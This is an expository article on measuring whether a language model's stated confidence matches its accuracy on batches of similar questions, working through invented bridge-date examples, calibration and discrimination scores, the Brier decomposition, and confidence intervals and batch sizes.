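# Testing whether a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on batches of similar questions

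## Stated confidence, question batches and what calibration means

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, can answer a question and state in the same reply how likely its answer is to be correct, either as a number ("80%") or as a phrase ("highly likely"). Researchers call this verbalised confidence. Anyone who has a set of questions with known answers can check it by asking the model the questions, recording each answer with its stated confidence, marking the answers right or wrong, and comparing the confidence with the marks.

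Users have a practical reason to do this themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no measurement of this kind in the public technical reports and model cards of nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them signals doubt about its wrong answers.

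Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence in three ways, which can disagree: token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and verbalised confidence, which is the confidence the model states. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of an answer's exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that a claim with many possible paraphrases may have a low probability in each of them. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models. Agreement can be measured without them, by asking the same question several times and counting how many replies match the original answer, but this takes extra runs and the model may repeat its mistake. *An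 Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) drew three further answers to each of 99 trivia questions from two models. On four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all three repeats matched the wrong answer. Verbalised confidence takes only a few extra tokens, but the stated number need not match the other signals. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean token-probability confidence on the same questions.

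### Why a single answer is not a test

Suppose a model says with 80% confidence that a bridge opened in 1931, and 1931 is right. This doesn't test the 80%, because a right or wrong answer would be compatible with 80% confidence, and also with 60% or 95%. A single answer can only contradict a confidence of 0% or 100%. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) make the same point in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of research on human judgement. They write that one false proposition does not discredit a probability of 0.7, but a judge who gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 are true, is poorly calibrated.

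So the test needs a group of answers, and somebody has to choose it. The bridge question belongs to many groups, such as questions about bridges, questions about dates, and questions on which the model stated 80%. The model's success rate may differ among them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) discusses it for algorithmic risk scores, where the same person falls under many classifications and each suggests a different probability.

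Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, distinguishes two ways of relating individual cases to groups. One is to choose a suitable group, observe how often the event happens in it, and assign that rate to the individual case. The other is to start with probabilities for individual cases and use groups to examine them. A check on verbalised confidence uses the second, since the model has already given a number for each answer. The tester still has to choose how to group the answers. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that the probability of an event that happens once can't be measured directly, so the evidence about any one number comes from the other answers in its group.

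A bad choice of group can hide large errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1960 experiment in which Clarke had five listeners identify words through noise and rate their confidence. All five seemed well calibrated when Clarke averaged over the five words he used, but they tended to be overconfident on the words that were hard to make out and underconfident on the easier ones.

### Forty bridges

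Take an invented batch of 40 questions, all of the form "In what year did this bridge open?", each about a different little-known bridge. The model replies with a year and a percentage. The tester compares the year with an independently established date, the ground truth, and enters a mark. Five rows of the record look like this:

| Item | Bridge | Model's answer | Ground truth | Stated confidence | Mark |
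|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quellby | 1931 | 1931 | 70% | right |
| 2 | Low Varden | 1908 | 1911 | 75% | wrong |
| 3 | Ostrel | 1874 | 1874 | 65% | right |
| 4 | Tamsin Ford | 1956 | 1956 | 70% | right |
| 5 | Merrin Street | 1927 | 1924 | 70% | wrong |

Each row is an item, made up of a question, the model's answer, its stated confidence and a mark. The model answers 28 of the 40 items correctly. It gets 7 right of the 10 items where it states 65% confidence, 14 of the 20 where it states 70%, and 7 of the 10 where it states 75%.

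### What makes questions similar

The bridge questions share a topic and a template, since only the name changes. They might also share a source, such as a single engineering register, which would consistently use "opened" to mean either the ceremony or the first traffic. Difficulty is harder to hold constant, because a question about a famous bridge would fit the template but would probably be easier than the others.

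Difficulty also depends on who is answering. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that get it wrong. With a group of eight models, this measure agreed only moderately with human-derived difficulty ratings. The rank correlations were 0.35 and 0.54 on two collections of mathematics problems, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A tester who picks "equally hard" bridges by intuition may therefore pick ones that are equally hard for people but not for the model.

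Lin and colleagues provide an early and close precedent for using batches of similar questions. Their test suite has 21 arithmetic tasks, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, which they split into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format. They drew 100 questions from each sub-task used for training and took GPT-3's success rate on those questions as the proper confidence for every question in the sub-task. They acknowledged that this method can go wrong because questions of the same form can differ in difficulty. For example, 10 × 10 is very easy but counts as two-digit multiplication, and because GPT-3 failed at most questions of that kind, the method might assign it low confidence.

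When the questions in a batch are similar, the model's accuracy on them is a useful estimate of how often it gets that kind of question right. If it correctly dates 28 of 40 obscure bridges, its success rate on such bridges can be estimated at 70%, though a sample of 40 makes the estimate rough. If half the batch were famous landmarks and half were forgotten footbridges, an accuracy of 70% might describe neither half.

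Using similar questions also makes it less likely that confidence merely follows obvious differences in difficulty. A model that stated 95% for every landmark and 50% for every footbridge would separate right answers from wrong ones quite well in the mixed batch, even if it could not tell which footbridge dates it had wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) raised the same worry about their own work, that a model trained to predict whether it can answer a question might be learning how hard the question is in general. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which partly answers the worry.

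Bao and colleagues show that the confusion is a real possibility. They reworded each problem in seven ways and measured how often a model's answer changed. This instability correlated at 0.53 and 0.56 with difficulty for the other models, and the link persisted among problems that the model under study had answered correctly. Because the figures measure instability of answers, they show that the risk exists but not how large it is for verbalised confidence. Confidence that follows difficulty is still useful to someone who asks a mixed set of questions, but not to someone who asks only about obscure bridges, whose situation resembles a batch of similar questions.

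One drawback of using similar questions is that a model may get many of them wrong for the same reason, such as having learned from a list that gives the year when construction began. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) considered an assessor who never learns the outcomes of earlier cases, like a model that answers 40 questions without being told which answers are correct. When the order of the events carries no information, such an assessor should expect to be well calibrated if and only if the assessor regards the events as independent.

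### The vocabulary, applied to the bridges

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are right. In a calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The bridge model is close to calibrated. Exactly 70% of its answers are right when it states 70% confidence, but the rate is also 70% when it states 65% or 75%, so it is five points underconfident at 65% and five points overconfident at 75%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that calibration is a property of a set of answers. Knowing that a set is well calibrated doesn't tell us which of its answers are right.

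The *calibration gap* is the mean stated confidence minus the accuracy over the batch. For the bridges, both are 70%, so the gap is zero. A positive gap means *overconfidence*. If the model had given the same answers with a mean confidence of 90%, it would have been overconfident by 20 percentage points. A gap of zero doesn't guarantee calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel, as the small errors at 65% and 75% do here.

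The *base rate* is the share of items in the batch that the model answers correctly, again 28 of 40, or 70%. It equals the accuracy, but has a separate name because it also serves as the best available estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct before anyone looks at its stated confidence. It depends on the model as well as the questions, so a second model would have its own base rate on the same 40 bridges.

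*Discrimination* is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The bridge model has no discrimination, since its mean confidence is 70% on both its 28 right answers and its 12 wrong ones. A user who sees 75% on one date and 65% on another therefore has no reason to trust the first more. If the model had stated 90% for every right answer and 30% for every wrong one, its discrimination would have been perfect but its calibration worse, because all the answers given 90% would have been right and all those given 30% wrong. A model can also tend to state higher confidence when it is wrong, which *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found in three of the six models it tested on judging the age of writers.

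### Where the method comes from

Weather forecasters kept the first large records comparing stated confidence with accuracy. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions he had rated by confidence: 98.5% of those rated "almost certain" came true, as did 78.7% of those rated "doubtful". Cooke was long thought to be the first to treat forecast uncertainty explicitly, but *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) reports that earlier work has since been found. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* says the US weather service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. Within a few years, its forecasts for the nearest period differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points. Psychologists who studied the same question got less favourable results. In 1957 Joe Adams flashed words at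 his subjects and told them to state their confidence as the percentage of answers at that level they expected to get right, which amounts to asking them to be calibrated. Five years later Oskamp had undergraduates judge from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric cases. Their mean confidence was 78%, but they were right 70% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who describe both studies, found overconfidence in most of the tasks they reviewed.

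Research on the calibration of language models began with token probabilities. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the token probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express its confidence in numbers or words, and Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Training chat models on human preferences then seemed to damage the calibration of their token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models for their confidence directly. The stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, which the researchers had to estimate from ten repeated answers because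 many of the models did not reveal them. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, however, found that models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but were right much less often than that. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, suspected that such disagreements came from the way each group had asked for the number. They compared 17 prompting methods on 11 models and found that the wording mattered a great deal.

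## What the definitions imply about scores and constant confidence

The usual scores need only two numbers for each item $i$: the model's stated confidence $c_i$, between 0 and 1, and the mark $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The batch has $n$ items, and their average mark is the base rate $a$. Much of what we can learn about a model from a score follows from these definitions by algebra alone.

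### The four scores

In these symbols, the calibration gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - a$$

Because errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the items into groups with similar confidence, known as bins, and measures the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each. ECE is the average of these distances, with larger groups counting for more. If group $k$ has $n_k$ items, mean confidence $\bar{c}_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, then

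$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|a_k - \bar{c}_k\right|$$

The earlier bridge model stated 65% confidence on ten items, 70% on twenty and 75% on ten, and it was right 70% of the time at each level. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.025.

ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers. With five bins, each 20 percentage points wide, all 40 bridges would fall between 60% and 80%, and the ECE of the same answers would be zero. ECE is never smaller than the size of the calibration gap, and the two are equal when there is only one group. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) scored 842 questions with 10 bins and again with 15. The ECE of verbalised confidence rose from 0.033 to 0.037, while that of a probe, a simple classifier trained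 on the model's internal activations, rose from 0.034 to 0.050. The two methods were nearly tied with 10 bins but clearly differed with 15. Testers who use verbalised confidence can often avoid this problem by making each stated value its own group, because models tend to state only a few distinct values.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and mark:

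$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and a wrong one adds 0.81. A model that states 50% on every item scores 0.25 whether its answers are right or wrong. The bridge model does better, with a score of 0.211.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name from signal detection, but it is easier to understand as a count of pairs. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. If $n_R$ answers are right and $n_W$ are wrong,

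$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs where right is higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_R \times n_W}$$

The bridge model's 28 right and 12 wrong answers make 336 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 105 pairs, the wrong answer does in another 105, and the other 126 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (105 + 63) / 336 = 0.5, which means no discrimination. Ties are common when a model states few distinct confidence values, so the score can depend heavily on how they are counted. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense print a formula that counts only the pairs where the right answer has strictly higher confidence, which, taken literally, would give 0.31 here.

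### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the Brier score into three terms. If the tester groups the items by stated confidence, so that everything in group $k$ has the same value $c_k$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability error}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

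Reliability error measures miscalibration. It resembles ECE but squares the distances, so large errors count disproportionately. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. It is subtracted because larger differences lower the Brier score. The last term depends only on the base rate and is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right. In weather forecasting, this term describes how unpredictable the weather is. For a language model, it also depends on the model, since a model that knows more has a different base rate on the same questions.

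The proof takes two steps. In group $k$ a share $a_k$ of the answers are right, each with a squared error of $(1-c_k)^2$, and the rest are wrong, each with a squared error of $c_k^2$. The average over the group is

$$a_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-a_k)c_k^2 = (c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

The first part on the right, averaged over the groups, is the reliability error. The second part averages to $a(1-a)$ minus the resolution, which is the variance of the group accuracies around $a$.

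Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more intuitive reading. The reliability error is the amount by which the Brier score falls when each stated confidence is replaced with the accuracy of its group. Resolution is how much better these corrected confidences score than a forecast that always states the base rate. It therefore measures how useful the model's confidence would be after its calibration was corrected.

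The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if each group contains a single stated value. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that bins with mixed values need two more terms, one for the variance of confidence within bins and one for the covariance of confidence and outcome within bins. In its example of 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the Brier score was 0.19, and with few bins the three-term sum was up to 25% too high. Grouped by value, the bridge model's terms are 0.00125 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21125, which is its Brier score. In a single bin, they are 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and the missing 0.00125 is the variance between 65%, 70% and 75%. Even when the decomposition is exact for a batch, its terms are biased estimates of how the model would do on many more questions, as Ferro and Fricker (2012) note in *A bias-corrected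 decomposition of the Brier score*.

### Stating the same number every time

Suppose a model states the same confidence $c$ on every item. All the items are then in one group, whose accuracy is the base rate $a$, and the scores follow directly:

- ECE is $|c - a|$.
- Resolution is 0, because the only group has the same accuracy as the batch.
- AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie.
- The Brier score is $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$.

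If $c$ equals $a$, then ECE is zero and the Brier score is $a(1-a)$. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a user cannot tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Better binning would not reveal this problem, because the constant model satisfies the definition of calibration itself. Recent papers on language models often point out the problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) does so immediately after defining calibration, and *CALIBER* (2026) gives it as the reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score.

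A model that always states the same confidence can have a low ECE even if that confidence doesn't exactly match its accuracy. If it always states 95%, its ECE is at most 0.05 on any batch where its accuracy is between 90% and 100%, but 0.35 on a batch where it gets 60% right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. A low ECE on one batch may therefore mean only that the questions were easy enough for the model's accuracy to be close to its usual confidence.

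Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, checked the constant case by simulation. They created 100,000 questions with ten answers each and gave each question its own chance of a right answer, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An estimator that always stated 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50, as the algebra predicts. A second estimator, which stated each question's chance of a right answer regardless of which answer it was rating, had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. It could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so all its discrimination came from differences in difficulty between questions. In a batch where every question was equally hard for the model, it would always state the same number and its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

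### Two models with 30 right answers each

Two more models answer the 40 bridge questions, and each gets 30 right, so the base rate is 75% for both. Model A states 75% confidence every time. Model B states 90% on 28 questions, of which it gets 26 right, and 40% on the other 12, of which it gets 4 right.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.04 |
| Reliability error | 0 | 0.0019 |
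| Resolution | 0 | 0.0744 |
| Uncertainty, a(1 − a) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.115 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Model A scores the same as the constant model at the base rate. Model B is right 92.9% of the time when it states 90% and 33.3% of the time when it states 40%. It is slightly underconfident on the first group and slightly overconfident on the second, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.029 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.04. Its mean confidence is 75%, which equals its overall accuracy, so its calibration gap is zero. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 30 × 10 = 300 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 26 × 8 = 208 pairs, and 84 pairs are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (208 + 42) / 300 = 0.83.

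Model A has the better ECE, but Model B is more useful to someone who has time to look up only 12 of the 40 dates. With Model B, the user can look up the 12 dates given 40% confidence and find 8 of the 10 errors. Model A gives no reason to pick one date over another, and 12 dates chosen at random would contain 3 errors on average. After the user corrects the errors found, 2 wrong dates remain from Model B and about 7 from Model A. Model B also has the better Brier score, because its small reliability error adds much less to the score than its resolution subtracts.

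Resolution is the same whether higher confidence goes with higher or lower accuracy. If Model B had stated 40% on the 28 items where it was mostly right and 90% on the 12 where it was mostly wrong, its resolution would still be 0.0744. Its AUROC would be 0.17, and a user who trusted the more confident answers more would do worse than one who ignored the stated confidence. A tester therefore needs AUROC, or each group's confidence and accuracy, to tell the two cases apart.

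Ghosh and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data, using small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual questions and mathematics problems. To measure verbalised confidence, they had the model choose one of five labels, from certainty to no idea, and converted the labels into probabilities. They compared this with agreement among ten sampled answers on the 842 questions that had both signals, where overall accuracy was 28%. Verbalised confidence had a lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The researchers attribute its low ECE to values that clustered near the base rate.

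The comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers had already calibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set, and because the 842 questions came from ten such combinations with different accuracies. Calibrating an uninformative signal moves it towards the base rate, so some clustering was to be expected. Some of verbalised confidence's resolution probably comes from the differences in accuracy, so its resolution may have been even lower on questions of a single kind. Agreement also takes about ten times as much computation.

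### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a worse expected score. For the Brier score, if an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected squared error is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest only when $c = p$.

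Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the score were the distance between confidence and mark, without squaring. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then have an expected score of 0.42 if it stated 70% and 0.30 if it stated 100%, so it would do best by exaggerating. With squared distances, the expected scores are 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

ECE also can't always distinguish informative confidence from constant confidence. Suppose each of Model B's answers has a true chance of being correct of 26/28 in the first group and 4/12 in the second. Stating those probabilities gives an ECE of zero on this batch, but so does stating 75% every time. A developer who chose or trained models by ECE alone would therefore have no reason to prefer the informative version. The Brier score distinguishes them, at 0.113 for the true probabilities and 0.1875 for the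 constant.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper, but a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes it infinite, which is awkward for models that sometimes state 100%. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Siegert credits Bröcker with showing in 2009 that every proper score, not just the Brier score, divides into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

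A score can be proper without being a measure of calibration. The Brier score includes $a(1-a)$, which falls as accuracy rises above 50%, so a more accurate model can get a lower score even if its confidence is less well calibrated. Suppose Model C states 75% on all 40 bridges, as Model A does, but gets 38 right. It is underconfident by 20 percentage points and has no discrimination. Its Brier score is 0.2² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875, which is less than half of Model A's and lower than Model B's.

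One remedy is to compare each model's Brier score with $a(1-a)$, the score it would get by stating its own base rate every time. Model B's 0.115 is 39% below its benchmark of 0.1875. Model A's score equals its benchmark, and Model C's 0.0875 is well above its benchmark of 0.0475. The benchmark favors the constant forecast, because the base rate is known only after the answers are marked. Reporting the reliability error and the resolution separately is more informative, since it shows whether a poor result comes from miscalibration or from a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

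Proper scoring rules also don't guarantee that a model trained on them will learn to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that mark and its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. They argue that this kind of training can only reinforce confidence values the model already produces, and before training it mostly produced a few high ones. They prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model states it. The best policy under the Brier score would have stated different confidences for answers with different chances of being right. The training instead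 shifted the model among its few habitual values until they matched its average accuracy, which moved it closer to Model A than to Model B.

### What weak discrimination costs

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that research on language models has paid too much attention to calibration and too little to discrimination. It is concerned with models that should withhold answers likely to be wrong. Such a model must distinguish its doubtful answers from the rest, and an average error rate is not enough for that. The same applies to confidence expressed in words, since a caution attached to every reply can match the overall error rate without showing which replies are doubtful.

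To estimate how many right answers a model would withhold in order to avoid wrong ones, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. They withheld the least confident answers first, until only 5% of all questions still had a wrong answer. By then they had also withheld 52% of the right answers. For every 100 questions, the model would go from 75 right and 25 wrong answers to about 36 right and 5 wrong, and would decline the other 59. About one in eight of the answers it still gave would be wrong.

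The share of right answers lost falls as discrimination improves. Yona and colleagues calculate that it is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and less than 5% from 0.95 upwards. In the literature they reviewed, AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Those values cover several kinds of confidence signal, including agreement among repeated answers, so they are not specific to verbalised confidence. Yona and colleagues suspect that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their errors from their knowledge, but they acknowledge the opposing view that models do represent which statements are true and that better methods could extract this.

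The simulated percentages depend on the distributions Yona and colleagues chose, as Models A and B help to show. Withholding Model B's 12 answers at 40% leaves 2 wrong answers among 40 questions, or 5%. It also withholds 4 of the 30 right answers, or 13%, whereas the simulation lost 28% at a slightly higher AUROC (0.85, compared with Model B's 0.83). Model B loses fewer right answers because its errors are concentrated in one group. No cut-off helps with Model A, since any cut-off keeps all 40 answers or none. Withholding its answers at random until the error rate reached 5% would discard 80% of the right ones. AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, so two models with similar values can differ at the cut-off a user cares about. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the share of right answers kept against the share of wrong answers remaining, instead of using ECE or a single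 AUROC figure.

### When the probability itself enters a decision

Calibration still matters despite the case for discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so raising them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged. They consider AUROC less useful than calibration once people rely on a model, because people and automated systems act on the confidence values themselves.

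Suppose Model D gives the same answers as Model B but states 99% where Model B states 90%, and 98% where Model B states 40%. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83 and the resolution still 0.0744. But only a third of the answers given 98% are right, so ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.237 and the Brier score from 0.115 to 0.241, which is worse than Model A's.

A user who has to decide whether to check each answer will notice the difference. Suppose that looking up a date takes one minute and always reveals the truth, while an undetected error costs five minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 20%, that is, when the confidence is below 80%. A user who takes the stated numbers at face value gets these results:

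| Model | Answers checked | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (75% throughout) | 40 | 0 | 40 minutes |
| B (90% and 40%) | 12 | 2 | 22 minutes |
| D (99% and 98%) | 0 | 10 | 50 minutes |

Model B costs the least, as expected from its discrimination. But Model A, which has no discrimination, costs less than Model D, which has as much as Model B. A user can tell from Model A's constant 75% that dates of this kind are worth checking, while a user who relies on Model D's numbers checks nothing. A calibrated constant can therefore help a user make one decision about the whole batch, but not decide which answers to treat differently.

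Real models can also have one of the two properties without the other. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that confidence values for open models from several families had strong discrimination but a high ECE. These values came from output probabilities and from the models' assessments of their own answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), which studies medical questions that mention a patient's sexual orientation or religion, notes that the ranking of answers can hold steady or improve while the probabilities become less accurate.

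Miscalibration is usually easier to repair than a lack of discrimination. A user who marks a batch of Model D's answers can learn that about a third are correct when it states 98% and about 93% are correct when it states 99%. With those corrected values, Model D is as useful as Model B. The same correction would not help a user tell Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because Model A states the same confidence for every answer. The corrected values apply only to questions on which the model behaves as it did on the marked batch, and someone who asks a single question and sees "98%" has no corrected value to use.

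## How much a finite batch can show

The scores cover only the answers a tester has marked, but the tester usually wants to know how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. Its true accuracy is the share it would get right over a very large number of such questions. A batch of 40 only estimates this figure, even if the tester makes no marking errors, and the estimate can easily be 10 percentage points off.

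### An interval for the calibration gap

Model A stated 75% on all 40 bridge questions and got 30 right, so its calibration gap was zero. A confidence interval shows how far the true accuracy might be from 75%. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated batches. The Wilson interval, which suits counts of right and wrong answers, contains every true accuracy $p$ that is compatible with the observed accuracy $a$ in this sense:

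$$|a-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between observed and true accuracy in a batch of $n$ independent items. For 30 right out of 40, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. This result would also be consistent with a model that stated 65% or 85% every time, but not with one that always stated 90%.

Subtracting each end of the accuracy interval from the stated confidence gives an interval for the gap. If the model had always stated 85%, the observed gap would be 10 points, with an interval from −1 to 25 points.

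When confidence varies, the tester can take the difference between confidence and mark for each item. The mean of these differences is the gap, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Brier}-\text{gap}^2}{n}}$$

This gives an interval of about 13 points either side of zero for Model A, and about 11 points for Model B, which stated 90% on 28 items and 40% on the other 12. Model B's interval is slightly narrower because its confidence predicts some of the variation in the marks.

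The accuracy at each of Model B's two levels is less certain. It got 26 of 28 right at 90% confidence (Wilson interval 77% to 98%) and 4 of 12 right at 40% (14% to 61%). These intervals don't overlap, so the batch is good evidence of discrimination, meaning that the answers given with 90% confidence are more reliable than those given with 40%. But a batch this small leaves calibration uncertain, because the model could still be overconfident by 13 points at the 90% level and by 26 points at the 40% level.

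### Why the usual formula fails in small batches

The most common interval is simpler than Wilson's. It is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that same accuracy. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language model evaluations, and most of its examples have thousands of questions.

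Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on smaller sets. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 sets of marks for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. The nominal 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed marks, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals performed well at all sizes.

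The usual formula fails most obviously when a model gets every question right, because it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. A model that stated 98% confidence and answered all 40 questions correctly would then seem to be miscalibrated. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 91% to 100%, which includes 98%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual formula gave some intervals of zero width, and others that extended past 100%, on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools.

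They also recommend a Bayesian interval. Before seeing any marks, the tester treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $S$ right answers out of $n$, the probabilities of the possible accuracies follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. For 30 right out of 40, it also runs from about 60% to 86%. Given the starting assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, a claim that a confidence interval does not support.

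To check whether their result depends on the starting assumption that all accuracies are equally likely, Bowyer and colleagues kept that assumption but repeated their simulations with models that were mostly good or mostly bad. Coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual formula. They accept that the usual formula works for large sets of independent questions, but deliberately don't name an exact size at which it becomes safe.

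### How many items a test needs

A tester who suspects overconfidence can plan the batch size in advance. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence. The test assumes that its true accuracy is also 90% (the null hypothesis) and rejects that assumption if the observed accuracy is more than 1.96 standard errors from 90%. This would happen to a calibrated model about 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real gap of a given size between confidence and accuracy. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power.

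Let $p_0$ be the stated confidence and $p_1$ a lower true accuracy. The test detects the difference when the observed accuracy falls below $p_0 - 1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}$. For this to happen 80% of the time, the cut-off must lie 0.84 standard errors above $p_1$, because 80% of a normal curve lies below that point. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

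| True accuracy of a model that states 90% | Overconfidence | Independent items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 points | about 40 |
| 80% | 10 points | about 86 |
| 85% | 5 points | about 315 |
| 88% | 2 points | about 1,860 |

With 40 items, the test would detect a 10-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy only slightly more than half the time. Detecting a gap half that size equally often would take roughly four times as many items.

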